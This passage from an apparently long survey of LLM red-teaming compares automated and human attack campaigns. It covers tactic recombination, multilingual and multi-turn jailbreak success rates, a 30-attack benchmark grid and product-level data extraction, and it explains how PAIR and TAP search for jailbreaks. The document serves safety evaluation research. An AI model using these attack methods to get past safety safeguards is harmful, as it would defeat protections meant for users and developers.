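The breadth of the questions revealed differences between models that an overall score would hide. Zhang and colleagues put 24,250 of the questions to six open models and converted the ratings to a safety score out of 100. Llama 2 7B Chat beat Zephyr 7B by 87 to 76 overall and by 96 to 66 on crime, but Zephyr led by 84 to 79 on misinformation. GPT-3.5 also did the rating, so small gaps may not mean much, but Llama 2's 30-point lead on crime alongside a deficit on misinformation is hard to dismiss.

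Questions can be spread evenly over a taxonomy and still miss failures that the taxonomy leaves out. The eight kinds of risk all concern what a model might write, so they don't cover what it might do with a tool, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Adding more questions about the same eight kinds would not fill that gap.

### Recombining tactics that people have already found

A second approach starts from attacks already in circulation. An earlier method, WildTeaming, combined harmful requests with jailbreak tactics at random and had an attacker model write a message from each combination. Its collection contains about 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, which gives over eight trillion combinations of one request and two tactics. Random selection can try only a tiny fraction of these, and it doesn't use successful attacks to guide later choices.

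Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, a paper from the bank Capital One, replaced the random choice with a learned one. For each attempt, the system does the following:

1. It draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic.
2. A small neural network estimates how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a random score for each one from a bell curve with that centre and width.
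3. The attacker model writes a message from the combination with the highest score, the target model replies, and a judge gives a verdict.
4. The network learns from the verdict. If the attack succeeded, the system never uses that exact combination again.

The random draw in the second step keeps the search broad. Suppose the network estimates a 60% chance of success for a familiar combination and 40% for an unfamiliar one. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the unfamiliar combination gets the higher score about one time in six. If it were 0.05 for both, that would happen about once in 400 draws. A single setting controls the size of the standard deviations, so the operator can choose a cautious version that explores a lot or an aggressive one that mostly relies on what it has learned.

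Zymet and colleagues gave random recombination and both versions of the chooser 10,000 attempts each. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the results were as follows.

| | Random | Cautious chooser | Aggressive chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate by attempt | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |
| Successful attacks | 1,830 | 2,465 | 5,579 |
| Distinct requests among them | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |
| Distinct tactics among them | 1,696 | 2,136 | 3,435 |
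| Average similarity between requests | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.240 |

The aggressive chooser had three times as many successes as random recombination, but they covered only 8% more distinct requests. It had learned which subjects worked and kept returning to them, so it succeeded about three times on each request. The cautious chooser had fewer than half as many successes but covered 18% more requests. The aggressive chooser had the broadest coverage of the three when measured by tactics instead of requests. A team that wants examples for safety training would probably prefer the cautious chooser, while a team that wants to find a model's weakest areas quickly might prefer the aggressive one.

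Across the three target models, the cautious chooser reached 25% to 53% more distinct requests than random recombination with the same number of attempts. Its requests were also about as dissimilar on average, so the gain in breadth, though not dramatic, does not seem to come from mere variants. However, all three targets were open models, and the verdicts came from Llama Guard 2, which Zymet and colleagues acknowledge may have produced both false positives and false negatives.

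They also tested an aggressive chooser on HarmBench, with up to 150 attempts per goal. It succeeded on 93.4% of the goals against Llama 3 70B and on all of them against Mistral 7B. A method that found twice as many weaknesses in Mistral 7B would get the same perfect score, so the benchmark can't measure further gains in coverage on that model.

### How much of the breadth comes from people

These methods get much of their breadth from earlier human work. Capital One's chooser can only combine requests and tactics that others collected from the internet. Zhang and colleagues took example questions from the human attacks that Anthropic published in 2022 and trained their multi-turn attacker to imitate the people in those conversations. None of Anthropic's crowdworkers tested the models' ability to write code, so a program that learns from their attacks could easily leave it out too.

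Wei and colleagues measured the effect of removing such starting material from their own program. With a curated set of seed prompts, the program found 47 failures across all six categories; without them, it found 28 across four. They also removed the rule that made the program spread its search over the categories. The number of failures hardly changed, at 44, but all of them fell into two categories. The program apparently needed an explicit rule to search broadly, and the total alone would not have revealed that four categories were missing.

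Some programs devise their own tactics. Zymet and colleagues consider this valuable because the tactics may be new to red-teaming, but note that earlier attempts found only a few dozen new ones over many trials. GPT-Red independently found a class of attack that also helped to win a contest, which suggests that a specially trained attacker can do better. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts automated methods by what they keep for later use, which ranges from individual prompts and archives of varied attacks to whole attack algorithms. A program that keeps only prompts will mostly produce similar prompts, whereas one that can rewrite its own algorithm could, in principle, produce attacks that differ more from its starting material.

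### Coverage of languages

Automation has an advantage when the same test has to run in several languages, because few red teams have fluent attackers in all of them. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in seven languages, with five-turn conversations. Running each of its 1,485 opening messages on every model in every language requires about 62,000 conversations, which would take a person over 5,000 hours at five minutes each.

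The attacker model worked entirely in English. Software translated each of its messages into the test language and each reply back into English before the attacker wrote the next message. A conversation counted as a success if the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found at least one unsafe reply in it.

The average success rate was 40.9% in English, 53.0% in German, 59.0% in Arabic and 71.1% in Japanese. (The paper's average of 68.5% for languages in non-Latin scripts leaves out Arabic, which would lower it to 65.3%.) The difference was largest for some of the models with the lowest success rates in English. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest English rate of the six, at 27.0%, but reached 65.4% in Japanese, which Meta does not officially support for that model.

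Attackers succeeded more often in Japanese than in English and more often in longer conversations, and the two effects combined. On the four larger models, the first message succeeded 21% of the time in English and 34% in Japanese. After five turns, the rates were 36% in English and 62% in Japanese. A developer who tested only single messages in English would have seen about a third of the failures that the wider test revealed.

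A different judge, Llama Guard 3, gave rates four to five times lower but the same general pattern, so the ranking of languages is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Errors in translating the replies could have raised or lowered the rates.

Microsoft's red team got a more reassuring result with the Phi-3.5 models. It tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well, although the safety training had been in English only. The team says it does not know whether this holds for languages with less training data. The result partly agrees with the Amazon study by Singhania and colleagues, in which success rates on the first message were similar in English, Spanish, French and German and diverged only later in the conversation.

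Translating test requests also adds limited coverage, because a translated request still reflects the concerns of the person who wrote it in English. A translated American list will not include, for instance, an insult that depends on another country's history. Microsoft's team argues that testers need to redefine harms for different political and cultural settings, with help from people from those settings.

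People wrote 117 of the opening messages, and models wrote 1,190 after seeing human examples, so human and generated text can be compared directly. The human messages were the most varied, with an average embedding distance of 0.84, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for the two generating models. But in English, messages from the model that scored 0.77 led to success more often than the human ones (49.6% against 44.7%), so the more varied set was again less successful.

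The generated messages were also closely tied to the human ones. For each batch, the model saw five human examples from the same category. The privacy category had only six human messages, so each privacy batch started from nearly the same examples. Singhania and colleagues acknowledge that the variety and the range of topics depend heavily on these examples, and that a single group of people wrote them all.

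### Thirty attacks on ten models

The most useful evidence on kinds of tactic comes from applying many attacks to many models under the same conditions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 published attacks and ten models from 2025 and earlier. Its software uses language models to turn papers describing attacks into working code. All the attacks used the same benchmark, AdvBench, and GPT-4o judged every response. For three of the models, the average result hides a lot of variation.

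| Target model | Average ASR over 30 attacks | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR reported | Attacks with 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% | 15 |

Almost any attack would have revealed GPT-3.5 Turbo's weakness, but the result for GPT-5.1 depends heavily on which attack is used. A tester who used only TAP would have reported a success rate of 0%, and a tester who used one version of an attack called JAIL-CON would have reported 94%. The age of the attacks doesn't explain the difference, because an attack from June 2025 also failed completely on GPT-5.1, while one from October 2024 succeeded on 78% of goals.

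GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, looks very resistant on average. Half of the attacks never succeeded, and only five reached 20%. But one achieved 82% and another 51.1%. Suppose a team picks k of the 30 attacks at random. The chance that it includes neither of those two is

**(30 − k)(29 − k) ÷ (30 × 29)**

The chance is 63% with six attacks, the number in the Scale AI experiment, and still 24% with 15. The team would then publish a low success rate that was accurate for the attacks it had used.

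The success rates of attack families vary between models, so families are not a reliable shortcut either. Attacks that adjust to the target model's replies did best on average across all ten models. On GPT-4, they succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that take many samples. On GPT-5.1, they succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the sampling attacks. Attacks that put the request into a formal structure averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should test against a small but varied set of attacks instead of one representative method.

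Zymet and colleagues found that a large number of tactics worked, and suggested that their target models were guarded against certain subjects but not necessarily against kinds of tactic. That may be true of the Mistral and Llama models they tested, and the GPT-3.5 Turbo row would also fit, but these results show it is clearly not true of GPT-5.1.

Each attack in the grid ran with the settings from its original paper, so the attacks had unequal budgets, which may explain some of the differences between columns. The grid covers a wide range of tactics but takes all its goals from one benchmark. It also leaves out attacks that use images and those that need a model's internal parameters. Even a suite of 30 attacks covers only mechanisms that somebody has published.

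### What changes when the target is a product

A product has parts that no suite of written attacks will reach. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations. Some were bare models, and others were assistants, plugins and applications built around models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes five cases, and at least three of them lie outside anything that Jailbreak Foundry's 30 attacks could have found:

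- In a model that accepts pictures as well as text, the image input turned out to be much more vulnerable than the text input. A test that used only text would have missed the weaker of the two.
- In an application that processed video, the flaw was an outdated piece of ordinary software, which could have given an outsider access to the company's internal systems. The language model was not at fault, and nobody had to persuade it of anything.
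- An image generator had to decide the gender of people such as a secretary and a boss when the request did not specify it. The team generated 50 images for each request and labelled them by hand. There was no attacker at all, only an average user with an ordinary request.

The last case is a problem for any measure that starts from an attacker. Microsoft's team thinks a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to someone who worked to get it, yet most safety research assumes the user is hostile. Another of the five cases concerned chatbots' replies to users in distress. Such a conversation has no forbidden goal, and a tester needs some understanding of people to recognise a bad answer.

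Attacks on whole products may also combine several steps. In one operation, the team used the model to learn about the application's internal functions and eventually to run code that extracted private data. People wrote the messages by hand because each step depended on what they had learned from the previous one. The team reports that simple methods often work as well as attacks that require access to a model's parameters, and recommends trying the simple methods first because real attackers are more likely to use them.

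Microsoft came to regard fully manual testing as impractical because it had too many products, each with more functions than before. Its red team now uses PyRIT to generate variations of a message, run known attacks and score simple kinds of output, such as hate speech. People decide which risks matter, design attacks on the whole system and define kinds of harm that no benchmark yet covers. They also judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, because the team found language models less reliable judges in such specialised fields.

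This division of labour is plausible, and the team that described it built a leading automated tool, so it has no obvious reason to undersell automation. But the paper summarises the team's experience and doesn't report how many failures people and PyRIT each found, or whether either would have found the other's. The operations also predate attackers like GPT-Red, so some of the work the team reserved for people may now be easier to automate.

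Red-teaming practice seems to lag behind the available software. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones they could get. Few of the 15 used research on actual users to decide which harms to look for, so their coverage depended on what they happened to think of.

Microsoft has looked for more people as well as better software. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, July 2026) presents an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts who help Microsoft identify new risks. Adding regional experts would make sense if the main gap were knowledge of local harms, which more automated attempts would not supply.

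### Do people and programs find the same failures?

Whether a developer needs both automated and human red-teaming depends on how much their findings overlap, which the total for each method doesn't show. If a program finds every failure that people find, human testing adds only cost. If the two find mostly different failures, dropping either one means missing some, even if that method finds few in total.

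Wei and colleagues compared three human experts with their program on GPT-OSS-20B, giving each the same number of queries. The experts found 12 failures in five of the six categories, while the program found 47 in all six. This is rather striking because query limits usually favour people. But two simpler automated methods also found failures in all six categories, 18 and 23 in total, which suggests that the categories were not especially hard to cover for a program that had been told about them.

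There are other reasons for caution. Wei and colleagues chose the categories, which include unusual ones such as deceptive alignment and deliberate underperformance, and wrote instructions that directed their program to each. A test on somebody else's categories might produce a smaller gap. They also built the detector that identified candidate failures. One case they describe in detail, classed as data theft, involved personal details that the model may have made up.

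The paper does not report how many of the 12 failures the experts found were also among the 47 the program found. The experts may have added nothing new, or as many as 12 failures, enough to raise the program's total by about a quarter to 59.

In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded on all 29 prompt injection scenarios and the search program on 69%. As a rough estimate of overlap, both succeeded on 20 scenarios, people alone on nine, and the program alone on none. This compares a crowd of people with a single run of the program, so it doesn't establish that the program adds nothing. The two attacks may also have exploited different weaknesses in the same scenario, in which case fixing one might have left the other in place.

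Studies that match human and automated findings one by one on the same system are hard to find, and there may not be any. The missing number would be valuable for another reason, because it would give some idea of how many failures nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. If people find h failures, programs find p, and m are common to both, the same reasoning gives

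**estimated total = h × p ÷ m**

With Wei and colleagues' totals of 12 and 47, an overlap of ten would imply about 56 failures in all, nearly all of them found, while an overlap of two would imply about 280, most of them still undiscovered. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. Some failures are easy for both methods to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If people and programs search in different places, the estimate will be too high.

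A study that could settle the question would test one fixed version of a deployed product, including its filters, tools and documents. Human teams and programs would get the same time and money but no list of goals, because choosing what to attack is part of the test. Reviewers who did not know the source of each finding would decide which findings were the same. They could treat two findings as the same if one repair stops both, which the product's developers could check by repairing the flaw behind one and replaying the attack from the other. The reviewers would also record the type of harm, the type of tactic and the part of the product involved in each finding.

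The study would need at least two human teams and two runs of each program, because even two human teams would presumably find different failures when there are many to find. If the human teams shared 30% of their findings with each other and 30% with a program, the program would differ from a human team no more than the two teams differ from each other, and the developer could choose on price. If they shared 30% with each other but only 5% with the program, people and programs would be finding different kinds of failure, and the records of harm, tactic and part would show how those kinds differed.

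## Whether a red-teaming result can be repeated

Comparing the failures that people and programs find assumes that each would find roughly the same ones if it tried again. Advocates of automation often say that programs are more repeatable. Wei and colleagues, for instance, call manual red-teaming hard to reproduce and suggest that automated search can make testing more reproducible. But their "reproducibility rate" measures whether a failure the program has already found occurs again in independent trials, so a program could score perfectly and still find different failures each time it ran.

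### Replaying, rerunning and starting over

A replay sends the attacker's stored messages to the target model again, in the same order, and the model writes new replies. A rerun starts the same attacker from scratch, with the same goals, settings and budget, and the attacker writes new messages. A team repeats a whole campaign by returning to the original brief, deciding again what to attack, carrying out the attacks and judging the responses.

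Programs have no advantage in a replay, because software can resend a person's messages as easily as a program's, provided that somebody saved them.

A replay doesn't test an adaptive attacker, however. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, distinguishes static attacks, in which the attacker fixes every message before the conversation starts, from interactive ones, in which messages depend on the replies so far. Replaying an interactive attack makes it static. Suppose the target model originally answered the second message with a general outline, and the attacker used the third message to ask about one item in it. If a newer model refuses to give the outline, the stored third message refers to an item that isn't in the new conversation. The replay will probably fail, whereas a live attacker would have read the refusal and tried something else.

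A successful replay of an attack script proves that the weakness is still there, but a failed one shows only that the script didn't work this time. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit in its tests, which used fixed conversation histories. It notes that testing an attacker who adapts to the replies requires an interactive procedure.

Replays are still useful for narrower questions. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) replays only the last few messages of an attack in a new conversation, to find how many are needed to reach the same score. *PsychJail* (2026) replays successful conversations against other models and reports a "replay ASR" separately from its attacker's live success rate. Its conversations could run to five turns, but the median successful attack took only one, so most of these replays probably depend on a single message. They are weak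 evidence about whether longer attacks also work on other models.

### Why a program's results change

Automated testing can be perfectly repeatable when the target always responds in the same way. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes a program that ran ten times in each of four scenarios and produced identical counts of findings every time. Its targets were synthetic, with fixed responses. According to the paper, results should vary somewhat when the targets are real language models.

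Language models' responses vary because the models choose words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with five random seeds at several temperatures. Changing the seed flipped whether a model refused at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. A single response agreed with the result from several responses 92.5% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) also found that some models' output varies at temperature 0, although a model should always pick the likeliest word at that setting.

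These differences accumulate over a long run. *Agentic Security* (2026), which is about programs that search software for security holes, reports that two customers repeated a scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. It also gives an upper bound on the chance that two runs agree throughout. If a run involves L random decisions, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, that chance is at most κᴸ, or about 13% for κ = 0.99 and L = 200. Two runs can take different paths and both succeed, so an attack success rate (ASR) may be much more stable than the transcripts behind it.

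A model's first reply can affect whether a red-teaming conversation succeeds. In the Amazon study by Singhania and colleagues, 29% of conversations began with a refusal, and only 6.64% of those eventually succeeded, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. These figures imply a success rate of about 74% for conversations that did not begin with a refusal. Part of the gap presumably comes from the requests themselves, since blatant ones are more likely to draw a refusal and harder to get answered later. But the refusal also stays in the conversation, where it can influence every later reply. If a model refuses the same opening message one time in five, a rerun could go very differently because of that one reply.

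Search programs have a similar problem, because they build later attempts on whichever early ones scored well. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) notes that a rerun of PAIR with a new seed takes a different path and ends with a different best attack.

The judge can change its verdict even when the response stays the same. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of practitioners, one participant complained that scores from judges such as StrongREJECT can vary for the same prompt. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example of ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three borderline, where each borderline response has a 50% chance of being judged harmful. Each time the judge scores the same ten responses, the attack success rate has a one-in-eight chance of being 100% and a one-in-eight chance of being 70%.

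In the paper's experiments, the judge gave ten verdicts on each response, and an attack counted as a success only if all ten were "harmful". With the judge at temperature 0, the ten verdicts always matched. At temperature 1.0, the success rate for Crescendo fell from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction says this effect inflates the ordinary single-verdict rate, but its results section reports a fall under the ten-verdict rule. That rule is very strict, since a response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time would pass all ten checks only 35% of the time. The result suggests that many responses were borderline for this judge, but an ordinary attack success rate would probably move by much less than 54 points.

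Setting every temperature to 0 makes results more repeatable but not more accurate. A judge can make the same mistake every time, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to think that judges make many. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, object to using temperature 0 for the target model because chatbots in ordinary use choose their words partly at random. A model that refuses reliably at temperature 0 may still sometimes produce harmful content for real users.

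A tester who controls all these settings may still not control the models. *AgentXploit* (2026), a paper on attacking AI agents, notes that companies can change the models they host and that outside software packages and services can disappear. An automated test may depend on three hosted models, as target, attacker and judge, and a change to any of them can change the ASR. Human tests can be affected too. The Scale AI experiment used GPT-4o for its final verdicts, so anyone repeating it would need the same version or would have to rejudge the original responses with a new model.

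### How far repeated runs spread

Few papers measure this variation. According to Beyer and colleagues, papers on attacks and defences rarely report any uncertainty at all.

Some studies, however, have run the same attack several times. They include *MUSE* (a multi-turn attack from 2025, not the testing platform of the same name) and *Divide and Inject* (2026), which repeated two searches for prompt injections. Another is *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), in which an attacker model tries to manipulate AI agents in conversation. Shen and colleagues repeated their multi-turn attack, and Monteuuis and colleagues ran four well-known attacks with five seeds.

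| Study | What the team repeated | Runs | Spread of the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MUSE* | One attack on five models, with JailbreakBench goals | 5 | Standard deviation 0.5 to 1.8 points |
| *Divide and Inject* | Two searches on four models, 81 cases each | 3 | Standard deviation 0.7 to 5.8 points |
| *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* | Six combinations of model and scenario | 3 | Standard deviation 0 to 11.5 points |
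| Shen and colleagues | One attack on 42 cases | 3 | 66.7%, 69.0% and about 78.6% |
| Monteuuis and colleagues | Four attacks, about ten goals | 5 | Range of up to 20 points in most set-ups, 50 in one |

(The 78.6% follows from the other two rates and the reported average of 71.4%.)

Much of the difference between these studies comes from the number of goals. With ten goals, a range of 20 percentage points means two goals switched between success and failure. The deviations in the social engineering study match tests of ten and six tasks, where one task moves the rate by 10 or 17 points.

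The mix of goals matters as well. If the i-th goal has a chance pᵢ of success in any one run, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the ASR between reruns is

**√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ÷ n**

Suppose an attack has an ASR of 60% on 50 goals. If it always succeeds on 30 of them and never on the other 20, every rerun will give exactly 60%. If it instead has a 60% chance of success on each goal, the standard deviation across reruns is about 7 points. The low standard deviations for *MUSE* suggest that its goals were closer to the first case. Against Llama 3 70B, its ASR averaged 31.2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, whereas an equal chance of success on each of 100 goals would have given 4.6 points.

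Rankings held up better than absolute rates. In *Divide and Inject*, the same search had the higher average on all four models, and Monteuuis and colleagues found the same order of set-ups with every seed. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that papers needn't report the target model's temperature. That seems too lenient, because changing the temperature moved some rates by up to 18 points, and another team would need to know the setting to try to match a published figure.

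Automated results often repeat only approximately. But a team can run an automated attack program five times and measure how much the results vary, which hardly anyone could do with a human campaign.

### Why human campaigns vary

Human red-teamers differ in skill and in how many attacks they make. About 50 of the 324 workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study produced about 80% of the attacks, and the team estimated statistically that some workers were much more effective than others. A second campaign might easily recruit fewer of the best attackers. The team's main conclusions about the models held after it adjusted for both differences, so a varied group of testers can support a comparison between models if the same group attacks all of them.

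The effect on a small company's test could be larger. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which teams tried to extract secrets from defended language models. Of the 65 attack teams in the chat data, 35 extracted at least one secret. A company that hired one of these teams at random would have had a 46% chance of choosing one that had extracted no secrets. If it had hired two, the chance that neither had extracted any would have been 21%.

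Instructions also affect what people look for. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) sorted samples of nearly 4,000 conversations from each of several campaigns by topic. Anthropic's workers and the participants in an exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, both had fairly open-ended instructions but concentrated on different subjects. A cluster of requests for help with malicious acts contained 797 of Anthropic's conversations and 35 of DEF CON's. The two groups also attacked different models under different conditions, so instructions alone can't explain the difference.

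People learn during a campaign, too. Some of Anthropic's workers settled on a template and produced new attacks by swapping a word or two, which paid well because they were paid per task. Testers can't unlearn what they picked up in a week on a model, so the same people cannot repeat the campaign exactly, and new people bring different skills. A program can start again with an empty memory, but if it learns from its own results, as Capital One's chooser does, the team has to save its starting state.

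### How STAR structures human work

The STAR method, from Google DeepMind, makes human campaigns easier to compare by generating the instructions. For each task, software randomly picks a rule for the target model to break, a level of hostility (low, medium or high), and a use for the red-teamer to imitate, such as looking for information. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, it also picks a demographic group. The red-teamer chooses a topic and then writes freely, for about 16 turns on average. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers used the method to produce 8,360 conversations.

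A second team could draw tasks from the same lists in the same proportions, so differences between the two campaigns would be less likely to come from the choice of topic. People followed STAR's instructions, since the most common topics were the ones given there. Weidinger and colleagues claim only that comparisons become more reliable when campaigns use similar parameters. That limited claim is sensible, since the paper describes one campaign and doesn't show how closely a second would match it.

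Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that structured instructions may make it harder for experts to use their expertise, and that people can keep only so many parameters in mind. To catch failures that the rules don't cover, a team could set aside some time for free exploration and report those results separately.

Full logs also let researchers follow how a strategy developed. They can do this with the SaTML dataset because it identifies the team behind each conversation. If a later campaign finds less, they can check whether its testers started with weaker ideas or stopped before they had learned as much.

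### Whether raters agree

The same conversations can get different success rates when different people judge them. Anthropic's 2022 study found poor to fair agreement between raters, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 for yes-or-no ratings. Excluding the attackers' ratings of their own attacks raised kappa to at most 0.55, so those ratings explain only part of the disagreement.

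In STAR, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings in writing. If they were at least two points apart, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating, and the team kept all three. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 on a yes-or-no scale. Agreement was therefore not close, but the written reasons showed why people disagreed. For example, some raters thought that a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule and others did not, a disagreement that a clearer rule would settle.

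Other disagreements depend on who the raters are. Raters who belonged to the group a conversation targeted found a violation in 45% of cases. For raters outside the group, the paper's text gives 30% and its table gives 39%. The 39% figure is more plausible because the table's separate rates for hate speech and stereotypes are both 41%. A second team with a different mix of raters could get a different attack success rate even if neither team made a mistake.

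Newer figures can be much higher. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports rater agreement between 0.64 and 1.00 on responses in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Raters disagreed about harmful content in only 2.5% to 4.7% of cases, depending on the language. The paper attributes this agreement to clear guidelines, but the scores of 1.00 were for refusals, which software had flagged before people checked them.

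Agreement scores from different studies are hard to compare, even when they use the same measure. The African-language study used Cohen's kappa, which is

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two raters agree on 90% of responses. If each calls half of the responses harmful, chance would produce 50% agreement and kappa is 0.80. If each calls only 10% harmful, chance would produce 82% agreement and kappa is 0.44. A test of a very safe model can therefore have a low kappa even though the raters rarely disagree.

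### How many goals are enough

Part of the uncertainty depends simply on the number of goals. If the goals are a random sample and each has one independent result, the 95% margin of error for an ASR of p is approximately

**1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)**

If a test finds an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74% with 50 goals, or from about 54% to 66% with 240. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many goals. Beyer and colleagues give a similar example, in which 75 successes on 150 goals are compatible with a true rate of 41.7% to 58.3%. They found papers that used as few as 40 or 50 goals.

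If two attacks are each tested on a separate set of 50 goals and both succeed about 60% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates is about 19 percentage points. Testing both attacks on the same goals usually narrows this margin, because some goals are hard for both. Beyer and colleagues concede that small tests can still be informative if the difference is large.

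The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a defence stops attacks on all 50 goals, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a defence with a true attack success rate of 6% would still stop all 50 about one time in 22.

If the attempts on different goals are independent, such intervals already include the randomness in how models sample their replies, although Beyer and colleagues cite it as one reason to expect the real uncertainty to be larger. The intervals leave out anything that affects many goals at once, such as an update to the target model halfway through, a lucky start to a single search used for every goal, or the skill of the testers.

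Suppose six people each attack 40 goals, for a total of 240. If m is the number of goals per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person, the variance of the measured success rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the results were independent. Even a correlation of 0.05 almost triples the variance and raises the margin of error from about 6 percentage points to nearly 11.

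The margin also does not account for judge bias, the choice of attempt budget, differences between versions of an attack's code, or a poor choice of goals.

Repeated runs can capture part of what the formula misses. The study of mock tool calls ran PAIR searches with several seeds and attacker models, then simulated 10,000 repetitions of the experiment. Each simulation drew at random from the completed searches and the 60 test items, so the resulting intervals reflect variation in both. The attacker models stayed fixed, however, so a different choice of attackers could still give results outside those intervals.

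### What each side has to record

Another team can check a result only if the first team kept enough of a record. For automated red-teaming, the logs described in *AgentXploit* are a good example. They include the model's responses, its tool use, the verdicts, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and the reason each run stopped. STAR provides much of the equivalent for human red-teaming. Together with the sources of variation above, these two examples suggest keeping the following records.

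| Record | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Exact version, dates of the test, background instructions, filters, temperature | The same |
| Attacker | Code version, attacker model and its instructions, seeds, temperature, anything learned in earlier runs | Number of testers, experience, pay, training, earlier contact with the target model |
| Task | Goals, attempt budget, stopping rule | Goals or generated instructions, time limit, stopping rule |
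| Conversations | Every message, reply and tool call in order, including failed attempts | The same, with times and an anonymous code for each tester |
| Verdicts | Judge version, instructions and settings, and every verdict | Every rating with its reasons, relevant facts about the raters, and any later ruling |

Papers should also state their criterion for success. Wan and colleagues found that papers often adopt one from an earlier dataset, classifier or set of judge instructions without stating it. The human labels in Wan and colleagues' own study came from a single annotator, so readers can't tell how much a second person would have agreed.

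Red-teaming records are harder to publish than to keep. Ganguli and colleagues released their attacks but warned that most organisations have strong incentives not to, since the logs contain offensive material and may embarrass the company. The logs can also help attackers. Scale AI released many of its red-teamers' messages without the models' replies, so another team can replay those attacks but can't check the original verdicts on those replies.

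## How the same attack differs between its paper and the frameworks

Software frameworks often run PAIR, TAP and Crescendo with a different attacker model, judge, search limit or target-model setting from the one used in the paper that introduced the attack. As a result, PAIR may draw up to 90 responses per goal from the target model in one version and only three in another.

### PAIR

PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, built it from streams, each of which is a simple loop:

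1. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a candidate message.
2. The target model answers that message, with no memory of earlier candidates.
3. A judge decides whether the answer counts as a success.
4. After a success, the search ends. After a failure, the attacker model receives the message, the answer and the verdict, and writes a revised message.

PAIR treats a refusal like any other failed attempt, and the attacker model sees the full history of its stream.

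PAIR runs N streams of at most K rounds each, so it can draw up to N × K responses from the target model. The July 2024 version of the paper uses 30 streams of three rounds, or up to 90 responses. Chao and colleagues preferred many short streams because most successes came in the first or second round and the attacker model tended to get stuck in a loop in streams longer than 50 rounds. They also divided the streams among three sets of instructions, which made the attacks more varied.

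In its paper, PAIR used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge. The target model ran at temperature 0 and could write at most 150 tokens, or little more than 100 words. In a check against human labels on 100 responses, Llama Guard counted 7% of the failed attacks as successes, compared with 16% for GPT-4, but it missed 47% of the successful ones. A version of PAIR that uses GPT-4 as judge will therefore tend to stop earlier, sometimes on a success that Llama Guard would have missed and sometimes on a failure.

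### TAP

TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, extends PAIR. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, start from a single root, which contains the goal and an empty history. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several variations for every surviving branch.
2. An evaluator model removes variations that no longer ask for what the goal asks.
3. The target model answers each remaining variation separately, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10.
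4. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise, the program keeps the highest-scoring branches and starts another round.

A single stream of PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no pruning. As in PAIR, the attacker model has access to the history of its branch, and the program has no separate procedure for refusals.

The paper's settings are four variations per branch, at most ten surviving branches and ten rounds, with Vicuna-13B as attacker and GPT-4 as evaluator. If the evaluator removes nothing and no attack succeeds, the first round produces four responses and the second 16. Ten branches then survive, so each of the remaining eight rounds produces 40. The maximum is

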